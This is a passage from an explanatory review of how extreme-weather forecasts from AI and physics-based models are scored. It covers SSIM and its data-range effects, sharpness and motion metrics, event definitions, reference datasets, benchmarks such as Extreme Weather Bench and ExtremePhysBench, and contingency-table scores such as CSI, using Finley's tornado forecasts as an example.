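Some researchers calculate SSIM from plotted images instead of the underlying numbers, so the colour scale and map projection also affect the score. Baker, Pinard and Hammerling (2022), in *On a structural similarity index approach for floating-point data*, compared a plot of surface temperature from a climate model with altered versions of it. A map showing the global mean temperature everywhere scored 0.90, one with hot and cold swapped scored 0.85, and one with random values scored 0.34. When Baker and colleagues adapted the formula to work on the raw data, the constant map's score fell to almost zero.

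### How the data range can reverse a ranking

SSIM appeals to forecasters mainly because it can penalize blur, but whether it does depends on the data range. Suppose real rain has a standard deviation of 3 mm/h in every window, and three forecasts all have the correct local mean. The sharp forecast varies as much as real rain but puts much of the rain in the wrong places, so its correlation with the real pattern is 0.4. The smoothed forecast has the same correlation but only 60% of the variation. The flat forecast has no variation.

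| Forecast | Mean squared error | SSIM, *L* = 30 | SSIM, *L* = 100 | SSIM, *L* = 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 10.8 | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.89 |
| Smoothed | 7.9 | 0.39 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Flat | 9.0 | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

The sharp forecast scores best with a data range of 30, and the smoothed one scores best with 100. With 300, even the flat forecast scores better than the sharp one, and the ranking is the same as for squared error. This happens because *C*₂ grows with the square of the data range. Once *C*₂ is much larger than the variances, the denominator is nearly constant and only the squared error matters.

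A large data range also raises every score. The flat forecast's score rises from 0.08 to 0.90, even though the forecast and the weather haven't changed.

If the user doesn't set the data range, Lightning AI's *Structural Similarity Index Measure (SSIM)*, a widely used Python version, uses the maximum minus the minimum of the data. A dataset with one exceptional downpour can then get larger constants, and more lenient scores, than a dataset without one. Yi and colleagues fixed the range at 80 for radar reflectivity and used a 7 by 7 window. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Structural Similarity* (2021) compares commonly used implementations, which differ in such choices. Two published SSIM values are only comparable if the units, data range, window and selection of cases match.

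### Other image scores

Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) is mean squared error on a logarithmic scale, in decibels:

PSNR = 10 log₁₀(*L*² / MSE)

A higher PSNR is better. On any one map with a fixed data range, PSNR ranks forecasts exactly as squared error does, so it doesn't depend on how the errors are arranged and favours the same smoothing. The all-dry forecast in the one-pixel example has a PSNR of 58.6 dB. For comparison, the models in *SynWeather* (Xu, Gong and colleagues, 2025), which estimate one kind of weather image from another, score between 18 and 25 dB. PSNR does reflect the uniform 10 K error, which gives 20 dB with a data range of 100. Published PSNR values also need checking. The formula printed by Yi and colleagues has *L* where the standard one has *L*², which would lower every score by 19 dB if their code did the same.

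Pattern correlation is the ordinary correlation coefficient between the forecast and observed values across all the points of a map. Like anomaly correlation, it is unaffected by errors in overall strength. It is also unaffected by a uniform bias, so the forecast that is 10 K too warm scores a perfect 1. It is undefined for the all-dry forecast, because that map has no variation. If its constant is left out, the part of SSIM that compares structure is this same correlation, computed within the window.

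Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) feeds both pictures into a neural network trained on photographs and measures how much the network's internal responses differ. A lower score means the pictures are more alike. LPIPS can distinguish a crisp picture from a blurred one, but it has no physical units and doesn't measure whether a forecast crosses a dangerous threshold. Ebert-Uphoff and colleagues left network-based measures out of their study because it is too hard to tell what they respond to.

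### Measuring sharpness separately

Ebert-Uphoff and colleagues measured sharpness separately from accuracy instead of looking for one score that covers both. They tested ten measures from other fields. Some add up the differences between neighbouring pixels, which are large at sharp edges. Others use the strength of waves of different lengths, as a power spectrum does.

These measures have different scales, so the researchers converted them to a common one, the Gaussian blur equivalent. They blurred the reference map in small steps and calculated each measure after every step. The result is the standard deviation of the blur, in pixels, at which the reference map has the same value as the forecast. A result of 2 means the forecast is about as soft as the reference map after a 2-pixel blur.

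They applied this method to two rain forecasts by GraphCast, using forecasts by the American physics-based model GFS as the reference. For the flash flood, forecast two days ahead, the most useful measures gave a blur of 2 to 3.5 pixels. But GraphCast's heaviest rain was only about a third as heavy as GFS's, and most of the measures fall in proportion to intensity, so the researchers estimated the real blur at 1 to 2 pixels. For a band of heavy rain forecast about a week ahead, where both models had similar peaks, the blur was also 1 to 2 pixels. They present these cases as a demonstration of the method, since two forecasts are too few to judge a model. GFS is also smoother than radar or satellite observations, so a forecast that matched it would still be too smooth.

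When the researchers added random noise to a satellite picture of a cloud, every sharpness measure rose, though few people would call the noisy picture sharper. A network trained to maximize such a measure could therefore learn to add noise. Real radar maps also contain noise, so a model that matched their sharpness exactly would be copying some of it. Measures calculated from one map at a time also don't account for location, and neither does a power spectrum, so turning a square map by 90 degrees leaves them unchanged.

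A sharper forecast can also be less accurate. A diffusion model or other generative network produces one possible outcome instead of a blurred average. That outcome looks realistic, but it usually has a higher squared error and may be unlikely. Ebert-Uphoff and colleagues connect this to a trade-off between realism and accuracy that computer-vision researchers had already described in image restoration.

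A blurred map with more accurate positions may be more useful for estimating the chance of rain at one address, while a sharp map may be better for estimating the likely severity of a storm somewhere in the region, even if it puts the storm slightly out of place. A single sharp map also hides uncertainty that blur would show, so the researchers recommend producing several sharp maps and checking how much they differ.

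### Scoring motion and growth

In 2024, Kim, Seo and Choi proposed the *ACE Metric* (advection and convection error), a score meant to resist blur by treating the movement of weather features separately from their growth. Advection is horizontal transport by the wind, and convection is the rising of warm air.

The calculation uses optical flow, a computer-vision method that estimates how far each feature has moved between two pictures. It estimates the motion from the starting map to the observed map and from the starting map to the forecast. The difference between the two motions is the advection error, AE. It then shifts both later maps back along their motions and compares the changes in intensity that remain. The difference is the convection error, CE, although such changes can have causes other than rising air. The final score is

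ACE = AE + CE/AE

and lower is better.

In a test on a five-day forecast, the researchers blurred the HRES output with a 15 by 15 filter. The blurred version had the lowest RMSE (0.00139), ahead of GraphCast (0.00141), Pangu-Weather (0.00148) and the original HRES (0.00156). On ACE, the original HRES scored best (4.7), followed by its blurred version (5.5), GraphCast (8.6) and Pangu-Weather (9.1).

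The blurred version did well on RMSE for the same reason the ensemble mean did in WeatherBench 2. ACE ranks the original higher, but its formula is hard to defend. The researchers divide by AE so that growth counts for less when the motion is badly wrong, but as a result, better motion can worsen the score. In their test with moving handwritten digits, one network had an AE of 0.33 and a CE of 0.13, for an ACE of 0.72. Halving its AE alone would raise ACE to 0.95, a worse score. ACE is also undefined for a perfect forecast, because the formula divides zero by zero.

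A more recent rainfall paper, *Video Diffusion for Satellite-based High-Dynamical-Fidelity Precipitation (HiDFiP) Field Generation* (2026), also scores storm motion with optical flow but avoids this problem. It separately reports the error in direction, the average distance between predicted and observed motion vectors, and a score for heavy rain.

### When SSIM is worth keeping

Some nowcasting researchers still report SSIM alongside CSI. One reason to do so is that CSI at a single threshold can miss errors in the location and boundaries of intense rain cores. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *QWRF-Net* that these can matter more for warnings than average intensity. Suppose that rain in a storm core ranges from 30 to 80 mm/h, and a forecast has a flat 35 mm/h over exactly the same area. At a threshold of 30 mm/h, the forecast's CSI is a perfect 1. If the real rain has a standard deviation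 of 15 mm/h inside the core, SSIM's pattern factor there is only 0.04 with a data range of 100. Calculating CSI at 50 mm/h would also expose the error, but SSIM doesn't require choosing a threshold.

The results in *QWRF-Net* suggest that SSIM is a better guide to forecasts of intense rain when the cases contain a lot of it. The paper compares eight networks on SEVIR, a collection of American storm images, using radar estimates of the water in each column of air. Over all cases, an older network called ConvLSTM had a slightly higher SSIM than the diffusion model DiffCast (0.551 against 0.549), but DiffCast had the better CSI at the highest intensity threshold (0.130 against 0.107). Wang and colleagues also calculated SSIM for extreme cases only, in which at least 2% of the observed pixels over the forecast hour exceeded that threshold. In those cases DiffCast had the higher SSIM (0.171 against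 0.149), which matches the CSI ranking. The SSIM scores were also far lower in the extreme cases. QWRF-Net, the paper's own model, scored highest in both comparisons but fell from 0.571 to 0.181.

SSIM and CSI can disagree even without dry areas to inflate SSIM. Xu and colleagues tested networks that estimate microwave images of tropical cyclones from infrared ones. A U-Net-type network scored better than a vision transformer on SSIM (0.816 to 0.783) but worse on CSI at 300 K (0.741 to 0.792), RMSE, PSNR and LPIPS. The 300 K threshold is coarse, so the result reveals little about extremes, but it shows that a lead on SSIM alone is weak evidence of a better model.

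SSIM is most useful for checking the shape of storms that a model has placed roughly correctly. It gives no credit for a storm displaced so far that no window contains both the forecast storm and the observed one, and it cannot replace the count of hits and misses. It should be computed over the rainy part of the map, in physical units, with a fixed data range that suits the local variation.

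## Choosing the events and the observations

To compute event-based scores, evaluators must choose a yes-or-no definition of the event and a data set that shows where it happened. These choices determine the number of events, and some also change which model ranks first.

### Fixed thresholds, percentiles and records

The simplest definition of an extreme event is a fixed threshold, such as wind above 17 m/s. It suits users whose problems start at a known value, such as a crane operator or an agency with set warning levels. But the event's base rate varies by place. The Sahara exceeds 35°C on most summer days and Scotland almost never does, so a global score at that threshold mostly shows how well a model forecasts ordinary weather in hot countries.

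Setting thresholds by local percentile gives each location a similar base rate of events. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, set a separate heat threshold for each grid cell, calendar month and hour of the day, using ERA5 for 1979 to 2017. In every cell, 1% of the values from those years lie above the 99th percentile, which at a given hour means three or four events a year, or more as the climate warms. But an event defined by a percentile may not be dangerous. With monthly thresholds, an unusually mild January night counts as extreme heat. In a dry region, the 95th percentile of daily rain may be close to zero, so Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ExtremePhysBench*, count a day as extreme only if its rain also reaches 10 mm.

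A local record is a value beyond anything in the historical period. Thirty-nine years contain about 1,170 values for a given month and hour. If the climate were stable and the days independent, a new value would have roughly a 1 in 1,170 chance of being a record, less than a tenth of the base rate at the 99th percentile. But *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that hot records over land are now broken several times more often than they would be in a stable climate.

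Cases quickly become scarce as the margin over the old record grows. Van Velthoven and colleagues used a grid of 1.5 degrees and counted each land cell at each time as one case. In ERA5 for 2022 they found 5,129 cases of record heat, but only 28 that beat the old record by more than two standard deviations of the local monthly maximum. Neighbouring cells often belong to the same heatwave, so those 28 cases may represent only a few separate events. The number of separate heatwaves or storms therefore indicates the strength of the evidence better than the number of cases.

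Using a lower threshold as well gives a larger sample. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) found that four models ranked in largely the same order across a range of thresholds, up to record values. That study recalibrated every model's forecasts before scoring them, so the result may not hold for raw forecasts.

### Which data to treat as the truth

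Most AI models were trained on ERA5 and learned its systematic errors. Biegert and colleagues consider it unfair to score physics-based models against the same data that the AI models were trained on. The main alternative is ECMWF's operational analysis, which researchers usually take from the first moment of the HRES forecast and call HRES-fc0. Biegert and colleagues think this analysis slightly favours HRES because both come from the same physics-based system. It also favours AI models that had further training on it.

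ERA5 and HRES-fc0 differ more on extremes than on ordinary weather. Wessel and colleagues applied the same ERA5-based heat thresholds to both data sets over land in 2022. ERA5 had 622,799 record cases and HRES-fc0 had 795,818, but only 317,268 were in both. At the 90th percentile, 65% of the ERA5 events also appeared in HRES-fc0, compared with 51% for records. Many of the unmatched records were on similar days and in nearby cells. Some of the mismatch comes from differences in average temperature, because HRES-fc0 is cooler than ERA5 over much of the tropics and warmer over parts of the Arctic. A small offset like this barely affects RMSE, but it can determine whether a hot day counts as a record.

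The choice of reference dataset can also change the ranking. WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen are the operational versions of FGN and GenCast, and the training of both included HRES-fc0. Measured against HRES-fc0, they predicted record heat better than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble at every lead time. Measured against ERA5, the results were mixed, and the physics-based ensemble gave better probabilities for records at midnight UTC. An older GenCast trained only on ERA5 came last against HRES-fc0 but beat the physics-based ensemble against ERA5. Wessel and colleagues trace most of the newer models' shortfall against ERA5 to records that exist only in HRES-fc0. The models gave these records high probabilities, which counted as hits against HRES-fc0 and as false alarms against ERA5.

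Van Velthoven and colleagues found a similar reversal while keeping both the forecasts and the events fixed. They took the heat and cold records of 2020 from ERA5 and examined forecasts made two days ahead. GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and another AI model, FuXi, all had a lower RMSE than HRES when the forecasts were compared with ERA5 temperatures, but HRES had the lowest when they were compared with HRES-fc0. For wind records, HRES had the lowest RMSE with either data set. They recommend that evaluations state separately which data were used to define the threshold, select the events and measure the error.

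Weather stations provide a partly independent check. Both analyses use station reports, but neither WeatherNext 2 nor WeatherGen was trained on them directly. Wessel and colleagues used 5,778 stations and set each station's thresholds from its own history. The two AI ensembles again beat the physics-based one on record-breaking events, so their lead probably did not come only from scoring against HRES-fc0.

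However, all three ensembles did worse against stations than against HRES-fc0. The physics-based ensemble had no member as hot as the observation for 62–63% of station records, compared with 39–45% of HRES-fc0 records. For the AI ensembles, the share was 50–52% at stations and 9–21% in HRES-fc0. A grid value represents a whole cell, so a global model cannot reproduce every peak that a thermometer measures at one spot. Station records can also be affected by faulty sensors, poor siting and gaps.

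For tropical cyclones, the usual reference is a best track, a reconstruction of the storm's position, wind and pressure that specialists make afterwards from all the available observations. Best tracks include peak intensities that a coarse analysis smooths away, so they tend to favour models with finer grids. An evaluator who uses ERA5 instead may miss that a model's cyclones are too weak, because those in ERA5 are too weak as well.

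ERA5 is least reliable for rain. Its temperatures and pressures stay close to observations, but its rain comes mainly from the physics-based model's short forecasts, which estimate thunderstorms with simplified formulas. McGovern, Mandelbaum and colleagues (2026), in *Extreme Weather Bench*, point out that ERA5 rain often differs greatly from rain gauge measurements. A model trained on ERA5 rain learns these errors and scores well for repeating them when it is tested against ERA5. Radar is a better reference where available, but according to McGovern and colleagues, only the United States publishes quality-controlled radar data that cover nearly the whole country. Satellite estimates cover most of the world, and *ExtremePhysBench* uses one of them, IMERG, to find its rain events.

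### How a coarse grid erases peaks

Many evaluators average forecasts and observations onto a common coarse grid, as WeatherBench 2 does. *SAFE* (Masi and Balestriero, 2025) uses the 1.5-degree version of WeatherBench 2 because it had forecasts from more models than any other resolution. Averaging does little harm to large-scale pressure fields, but it can remove a storm from the data.

A cell 1.5 degrees wide contains 36 cells of a quarter of a degree. Suppose the wind is 40 m/s in four of them, where the storm's core lies, and 12 m/s in the other 32. The average is

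(4 × 40 + 32 × 12) / 36 = 15.1 m/s

which is below the gale threshold of 17 m/s. Averaging has removed the storm from the observations as well as from the forecasts. A model that predicted 12 m/s everywhere would have missed the core by 28 m/s on the fine grid. On the coarse grid its error is about 3 m/s, and its failure to predict a gale counts as a correct negative. Recomputing a percentile threshold on the coarse grid would restore the number of events, but they would then be windy regions instead of violent local winds. Keeping the highest value in each coarse cell, instead of the mean, would preserve the 40 m/s.

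The grid may also explain why two of the studies above seem to contradict each other. Wessel and colleagues used a quarter-degree grid and found 28% more heat records in HRES-fc0 than in ERA5, with many more threshold exceedances in mountains and along coasts. Van Velthoven and colleagues used a 1.5-degree grid and found 31% fewer records in HRES-fc0 than in ERA5. Averaging to the coarser grid removes much of the mountain and coastal detail, but the two studies also defined records differently.

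Sampling in time can also miss peaks. GraphCast forecasts in six-hour steps, so the hottest hour of the day or the strongest gust can fall between two steps. Van Velthoven and colleagues used data from two moments a day and note that these data do not resolve gusts or local peaks.

### Extreme Weather Bench

Ready-made event sets save evaluators from making all these choices, and make it harder to pick events that suit a favoured model. McGovern and colleagues released one such set, Extreme Weather Bench, in May 2026. It covers five hazards with cases from 2020 to 2024. They chose those years because many AI models had not trained on them, though some recent models have. The cases come from disaster databases, ECMWF's catalogue of severe events, published research and the news.

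| Hazard | What counts as an event | Observations | Main measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat waves | At least 3 days above the local 85th percentile | Hourly station temperatures | Errors in the highest temperature and the warmest night |
| Major freezes | At least 3 days below both freezing and the local 15th percentile | Hourly station temperatures | Error in the lowest temperature |
| Severe thunderstorm days | Days with widespread tornado and hail reports | Storm reports from the US, Canada and Australia | Overlap of forecast and observed risk areas; reports hit or missed |
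| Atmospheric rivers | Bands of strong moisture transport that reach land | ERA5 | Overlap, and displacement at landfall |
| Tropical cyclones | 98 storms that made landfall | Best tracks | Errors in landfall place, time, wind and pressure |

Each hazard has its own measures. For heat waves, one is the warmest night, because people who cannot cool down overnight are more likely to die. A forecast peak can arrive up to 24 hours early or late without penalty, which avoids the double penalty for mistimed peaks.

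Global models cannot simulate a tornado, so for thunderstorm days the benchmark uses an index that combines atmospheric instability with the change of wind with height. The forecast risk area is wherever the index exceeds a threshold. McGovern and colleagues spread the storm reports into a smooth probability map to get the observed area, then calculate CSI from the overlap between the two areas. For individual reports they count only hits and misses, because storms can go unreported, especially where few people live. In Australia, two reports are enough for a day to count as severe.

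A set that contained only disasters would reward models that predict disasters too often, a problem called the forecaster's dilemma. The benchmark therefore also includes "marginal events." For thunderstorms, these are near misses, days in the US and Canada with no tornado reports and fewer than ten hail reports. The marginal temperature events are less demanding because they are ordinary weather, large areas where the temperature stayed between the 16th and 84th percentiles for at least five days. A model could do well on them and still exaggerate moderately hot spells. The benchmark has no marginal events for cyclones or atmospheric rivers.

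McGovern and colleagues compared GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and the first version of AIFS Single with HRES. On severe thunderstorm days, the AI models had better CSI and false alarm ratios than HRES, but they generally predicted too much risk on marginal days. Their better scores on the severe days may therefore come partly from overpredicting severe weather. The AI models also beat HRES on the overlap score for atmospheric rivers in almost all cases, but this is weaker evidence because the reference was ERA5, which all three were trained on.

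In the 2021 Pacific Northwest heat wave, only AIFS predicted the peak temperature better than HRES at every lead time, and no AI model beat HRES on the event's low temperatures. All the models predicted the lowest temperatures of major freezes poorly at longer lead times.

For cyclones in the Western Hemisphere, the AI models mostly predicted the pressure at landfall better than HRES, though less well at longer lead times. In the Eastern Hemisphere, they predicted landfall winds uniformly worse than HRES. The benchmark compares a forecast landfall with the real one only if the two are within 24 hours of each other. The average error therefore leaves out forecasts that bring the storm ashore two days late or not at all, which makes it look better than it would if every forecast counted.

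### ExtremePhysBench

*ExtremePhysBench* (November 2026) tests whether the parts of a forecast storm or heat wave fit together as they do in the real atmosphere. Heavy rain, for example, needs winds that carry moisture into the region, and a tropical cyclone has a core warmer than its surroundings. A forecast could have only small errors in each of wind, temperature and humidity and still get these relationships wrong.

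The benchmark contains 820 events from 2022 to 2025: 314 of heat, 106 of cold, 275 of heavy rain and 125 landfalling cyclones. Heat and cold events are based on an index of how the weather feels to the body, and must last at least three days and cover at least 1,600 grid cells. Each event has one fixed target time, and forecasts made at different lead times count as separate tasks, for a total of 6,317. Fixing the target in advance prevents anyone from choosing a moment that suits one model, but the target may miss the event's peak.

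Wang, Liu and colleagues calculate physical diagnostics from the forecast and from ERA5, and then compare the two. Of the 25 diagnostics, ten apply to every event, five to heat and cold, five to rain and five to cyclones. If *E* is the root mean squared error of a diagnostic and *S* a fixed tolerance for it, the score is

100 × exp[−(*E*/*S*)²]

A perfect match scores 100, an error equal to the tolerance scores 37, and an error twice as large scores about 2. Doubling every tolerance would raise all the scores without improving any forecast, so the scores are useful only for comparing models. The models' ranking within each type of event stayed the same when the researchers halved or doubled the tolerances.

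The Chinese model FengWu had the highest overall score (46.0), followed by Aurora (42.6), GraphCast (42.4) and Pangu-Weather (42.1). The physics-based GFS came last with 26.8. No model was best at everything. For heavy rain, GraphCast best represented the amount of water vapour, while FengWu was better at the winds that bring it together. For cyclones, Aurora best represented the circulation near the centre, and GraphCast the warm core.

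The overall ranking was similar to a ranking by ordinary RMSE (rank correlation 0.89), but the two agreed less for cyclones (0.70). For Tropical Storm Meari in 2022, Pangu-Weather and GraphCast had RMSEs within 10% of each other for all 15 combinations of variable and height, but Pangu-Weather scored 38.8 for physical structure and GraphCast scored 29.3. The researchers selected this case to show that such differences exist, so it is not evidence of how common they are.

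The low score for GFS is not good evidence that physics-based models have worse physics. The AI models started from ERA5, which was also the reference, while GFS started from its own analysis. When Wang, Liu and colleagues scored GFS against that analysis instead, its overall score rose to 30.3 and its cyclone score rose from 41.7 to 50.2.

The diagnostic errors are also root mean squared errors, so a sharp feature in the wrong place can still lead to a double penalty. The benchmark avoids this for the cyclone-specific diagnostics by lining up the storm centres, but not for heat, cold or rain. The double penalty may have hurt GFS and FourCastNet 3, the two lowest-ranked systems, because their forecasts are not trained towards an average.

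A high score shows that a forecast agrees with ERA5, whose quarter-degree grid is too coarse to represent a cyclone's true peak winds. The benchmark also scores forecasts only inside real events, so it cannot measure how often a model predicts an extreme event that does not happen.

### What a single event can show

Many papers examine one famous disaster in detail. *Validating Deep-Learning Weather Forecast Models on Recent High-Impact Extreme Events* (Pasche, Wider and colleagues, 2024) examines three, comparing GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and an early version of FourCastNet with HRES. It scores the AI models against ERA5, and HRES against HRES-fc0.

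The first was the 2021 Pacific Northwest heat wave, which reached 49.6°C and broke Canada's record by 4.6 degrees. Across the region, HRES had smaller errors than the AI models in forecasts up to six and a half days ahead. In the ordinary summer of 2022, the AI models did better. Pasche and colleagues suggest that the AI models may have had trouble with temperatures beyond those in their training data.

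The second, a February 2021 winter storm that cut off power and water in much of Texas, gave the opposite result. Near College Station, GraphCast and Pangu-Weather predicted the wind chill much better than HRES did. A study of only one of these events would have reached the opposite conclusion about whether HRES was better at extremes from a study of only the other. Each event provides thousands of errors at different places and lead times, but they all come from one weather situation.

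Case studies are better at finding specific faults that a global RMSE would not reveal. The third event was a spell of humid heat in South Asia in April 2023, when the danger depended on humidity as well as temperature. None of the three AI models forecast humidity at the surface, so Pasche and colleagues used humidity at a pressure level slightly above it for GraphCast and Pangu-Weather, and left FourCastNet out. Both remaining models underestimated the danger over Bangladesh, but ERA5 and HRES-fc0 disagreed considerably about the surface humidity, so the true size of the error is uncertain without station data. In the Texas storm, maps of FourCastNet's errors showed seams between square blocks of 8 by 8 grid points, the units in which the network processes the map.

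The choice of disaster can also bias the comparison. Pasche and colleagues note that some events may have done so much damage because the operational forecasts were poor. A set of famous disasters would then contain more of HRES's failures than a random set of equally extreme events, and would make the AI models look better by comparison.

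## Counting hits, misses and false alarms

To check forecasts of an event, an evaluator turns each forecast and observation into a yes or a no, usually by asking whether it exceeds a threshold, and counts the four possible outcomes. The classic example comes from Sergeant John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps. In the spring of 1884, he forecast twice a day whether tornadoes would form in each of 18 regions east of the Rocky Mountains. Stephenson (2000), in *Use of the “Odds Ratio” for Diagnosing Forecast Skill*, gives his totals:

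| | Tornado occurred | No tornado occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Finley forecast a tornado | 28 hits (*a*) | 72 false alarms (*b*) |
| Finley forecast no tornado | 23 misses (*c*) | 2,680 correct negatives (*d*) |

As Glahn (2005) noted in a comment on tornado warnings, this table contains everything about such forecasts except their timing.

### The scores

Finley reported that 96.6% of his forecasts were correct. Critics soon pointed out that he would have been right 98.2% of the time by never forecasting a tornado. *Methodological and conceptual challenges in rare and severe event forecast verification* (Ebert and Milne, 2022) quotes a letter to *Science* that August, which remarked that any "ignoramus in tornado studies" could do as much. The other common scores give the correct negatives less weight or leave them out. In the formulas below, *n* is the total number of forecasts and *r* =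 (*a* + *b*)(*a* + *c*)/*n* is the number of hits expected from issuing the same number of warnings at random.

| Score | Formula | Finley |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (*a* + *d*)/*n* | 0.97 |
| Probability of detection (POD) | *a*/(*a* + *c*) | 0.55 |
| False alarm ratio (FAR) | *b*/(*a* + *b*) | 0.72 |
| Frequency bias | (*a* + *b*)/(*a* + *c*) | 1.96 |
| Critical success index (CSI) | *a*/(*a* + *b* + *c*) | 0.23 |
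| Equitable threat score (ETS) | (*a* − *r*)/(*a* + *b* + *c* − *r*) | 0.22 |
| Heidke skill score (HSS) | 2(*a* − *r*)/[2(*a* − *r*) + *b* + *c*] | 0.36 |

Finley caught just over half of the tornadoes, but nearly three-quarters of his tornado forecasts were false alarms. He had 28 hits, and chance would have given him 1.8, so he had skill. Stephenson thinks Finley's high frequency bias came mostly from a sparse network of observers. If so, some of the false alarms were tornadoes that nobody reported, and his score may be too low.

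The false alarm ratio is easy to confuse with the false alarm *rate*, *F* = *b*/(*b* + *d*), which is the share of non-events for which the forecaster issued a warning. Finley's *F* was only 0.026 because there were so many non-events.

CSI depends only on POD and FAR. Turning its formula upside down gives

1/CSI = (*a* + *b* + *c*)/*a* = (*a* + *c*)/*a* + (*a* + *b*)/*a* − 1

The two fractions on the right are 1/POD and 1/(1 − FAR), so

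CSI = 1 / [1/POD + 1/(1 − FAR) − 1]

For Finley's forecasts, CSI is 1/(1.82 + 3.57 − 1) = 0.23. CSI is never higher than either POD or 1 − FAR, and it gives misses and false alarms equal weight. A forecaster who catches every storm but issues false warnings half the time has a CSI of 0.5, as does one who gives no false alarms but misses half the storms.

### The three-cell storm again

The table below gives gale counts (winds above 17 m/s) for the storm that was equally likely to strike any of three cells, added up over the three possible outcomes. It also includes a forecast of 18 m/s everywhere.

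| Forecast (m/s) | Hits | Misses | False alarms | CSI | HSS | Expected MSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30, 6, 6 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.20 | 0 | 256 |
| 14, 14, 14 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 128 |
| 18, 18, 18 | 3 | 0 | 6 | 0.33 | 0 | 144 |

CSI ranks the sharp guess above the smooth forecast of 14 m/s, as anyone who needs gale warnings would want. But the forecast of 18 m/s everywhere has the highest CSI, even though it is just as smooth and contains no more information about where the storm will strike. HSS is zero for all three, because none of the forecasters know which cells are more likely to be hit.

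### Why forecasters use CSI

CSI became popular mainly because it leaves out the correct negatives. If Finley had also forecast "no tornado" for 10,000 cases in midwinter and been right every time, his accuracy would have risen to 99.3%, but his CSI would have stayed at 0.23. Ebert and Milne cite the statistician Ian Jolliffe's view that a closely related score is useful when the number of correct negatives is unknown, hard to define, or so large that it dominates other scores. They add that this number is usually known for rare, severe events, so they see little need for CSI there. On a global grid, the number is known but rather arbitrary, because it depends on how much calm ocean and how many quiet months the evaluator includes.

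CSI also scores a forecast at a stated level of danger. The satellite forecast that was 10 K too warm had a nearly perfect SSIM, but each storm cloud it missed would lower its CSI. According to Kingfield, the US National Weather Service computes POD, FAR and CSI to rate its warnings.

### What a forecaster gets for always saying yes

A forecaster who warns every time has no misses, so hits and false alarms together make up all *n* cases. CSI is then *a*/*n*, which is the base rate. This forecaster would score 0.30 without any skill where it rains heavily on 30% of days, but only 0.02 where it does so on 2% of days. A CSI of 0.25 would therefore be impressive where the base rate is 2%, but worse than always warning where it is 30%.

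CSI can rank a skilful but cautious forecaster below one who always warns. Suppose an event happens on 120 days out of 1,000, and the cautious forecaster warns on only ten days and is right on six of them. Those warnings are right five times as often as random ones would be, but their CSI is 6/(6 + 4 + 114) = 0.05, while warning every day scores 0.12. To rule out such rankings, Hogan, Ferro and colleagues (2010) argue in *Equitability Revisited* that a score should give all random and constant forecasters the same expected value, a property called equitability. The equitable threat score was meant to have this property, but they show that it is only approximately equitable. Its expected value for random forecasts is slightly above zero, and falls below 0.01 once there are more than about 30 cases.

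CSI also varies with the base rate, even when the forecaster's ability stays the same. Suppose a forecaster always catches 55% of events and wrongly warns in 5% of non-events. CSI is 0.49 at a base rate of 30%, 0.38 at 10% and 0.09 at 1%, because the same 5% applies to more non-events for each event. A model could therefore have a higher CSI in one region than another, or in a stormy year than a quiet one, without being better at forecasting.

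Percentile thresholds largely solve this problem. With the local 99th percentile as the threshold, forecasting the event every time gives a CSI of about 0.01 everywhere. But the evaluator has to choose whether to apply the observed 99th percentile to the forecasts or use the forecasts' own. If a model's winds are always 20% too weak, the error shows up as misses when the observed threshold is used. Using the model's own 99th percentile hides the error, because it makes forecast events as frequent as observed ones.

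### Why CSI rewards over-warning

Suppose a forecaster is considering one more warning, for a case in which the event has probability *p*. If the event happens, the warning turns a miss into a hit, which adds 1 to *a* and leaves *a* + *b* + *c* unchanged. If it doesn't happen, the warning turns a correct negative into a false alarm, which adds 1 to *a* + *b* + *c*. Using average counts, the warning changes CSI from *a*/(*a* + *b* + *c*) to

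(*a* + *p*) / (*a* + *b* + *c* + 1 − *p*)

Adding *p* to the top of a fraction and 1 − *p* to the bottom raises it only if *p*/(1 − *p*) is larger than the fraction itself. The warning therefore raises CSI when *p*/(1 − *p*) > CSI, which is the same as

*p* > CSI/(1 + CSI)

CSI is at most 1, so this threshold is never above 50%. Finley's CSI was 0.23, which puts the threshold at 19%, so he could have raised his score by adding warnings that were wrong four times out of five.

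Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, prove this rule for the best possible set of warnings. Their proof uses F1, a common machine-learning score that equals 2CSI/(1 + CSI) and so ranks forecasts in the same order as CSI. They also prove that a forecaster with no information gets the highest expected F1 by always forecasting the event, however rare it is.

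Suppose 100 out of 1,000 days have a 60% chance of a flood, 200 have a 30% chance, and 700 have no chance. Warning only on the 60% days gives 60 hits, 40 false alarms and 60 misses, for a CSI of 0.375. Warning on the 30% days as well gives 120 hits, 180 false alarms and no misses, for a CSI of 0.40. The forecaster now issues three times as many warnings, and most of them are false, but the score is higher.

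Warning at 30% may well be right, since missing a flood usually does more harm than a false alarm. But the threshold depends on how well the forecaster does in all the other cases. If a town has a 25% chance of flooding, a forecaster with a CSI of 0.2 raises its expected score by warning, while one with a CSI of 0.5 lowers it. The decision should depend on how much harm flooding and false alarms do to the town, which is the same whoever makes the forecast.

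### Reporting other scores beside CSI

Frequency bias is the easiest check on over-warning. In the flood example, it rises from 0.83 to 2.5. Hogan and colleagues point out that when the number of cases and the base rate are fixed, it takes two numbers to describe the table, so any skill score should appear with a measure of bias. But a frequency bias near 1 is not evidence of skill. Finley could have lowered his from 1.96 to 1 by tossing a coin to cancel about half of his tornado forecasts. Stephenson calculates that this would have reduced Finley's POD from 0.55 to 0.27.

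The Heidke skill score (HSS) is also commonly reported. It is zero for random warnings and for warning every time. Reporting the equitable threat score (ETS) as well adds nothing to the ranking of forecasts, because HSS = 2ETS/(1 + ETS), which always rises with ETS.

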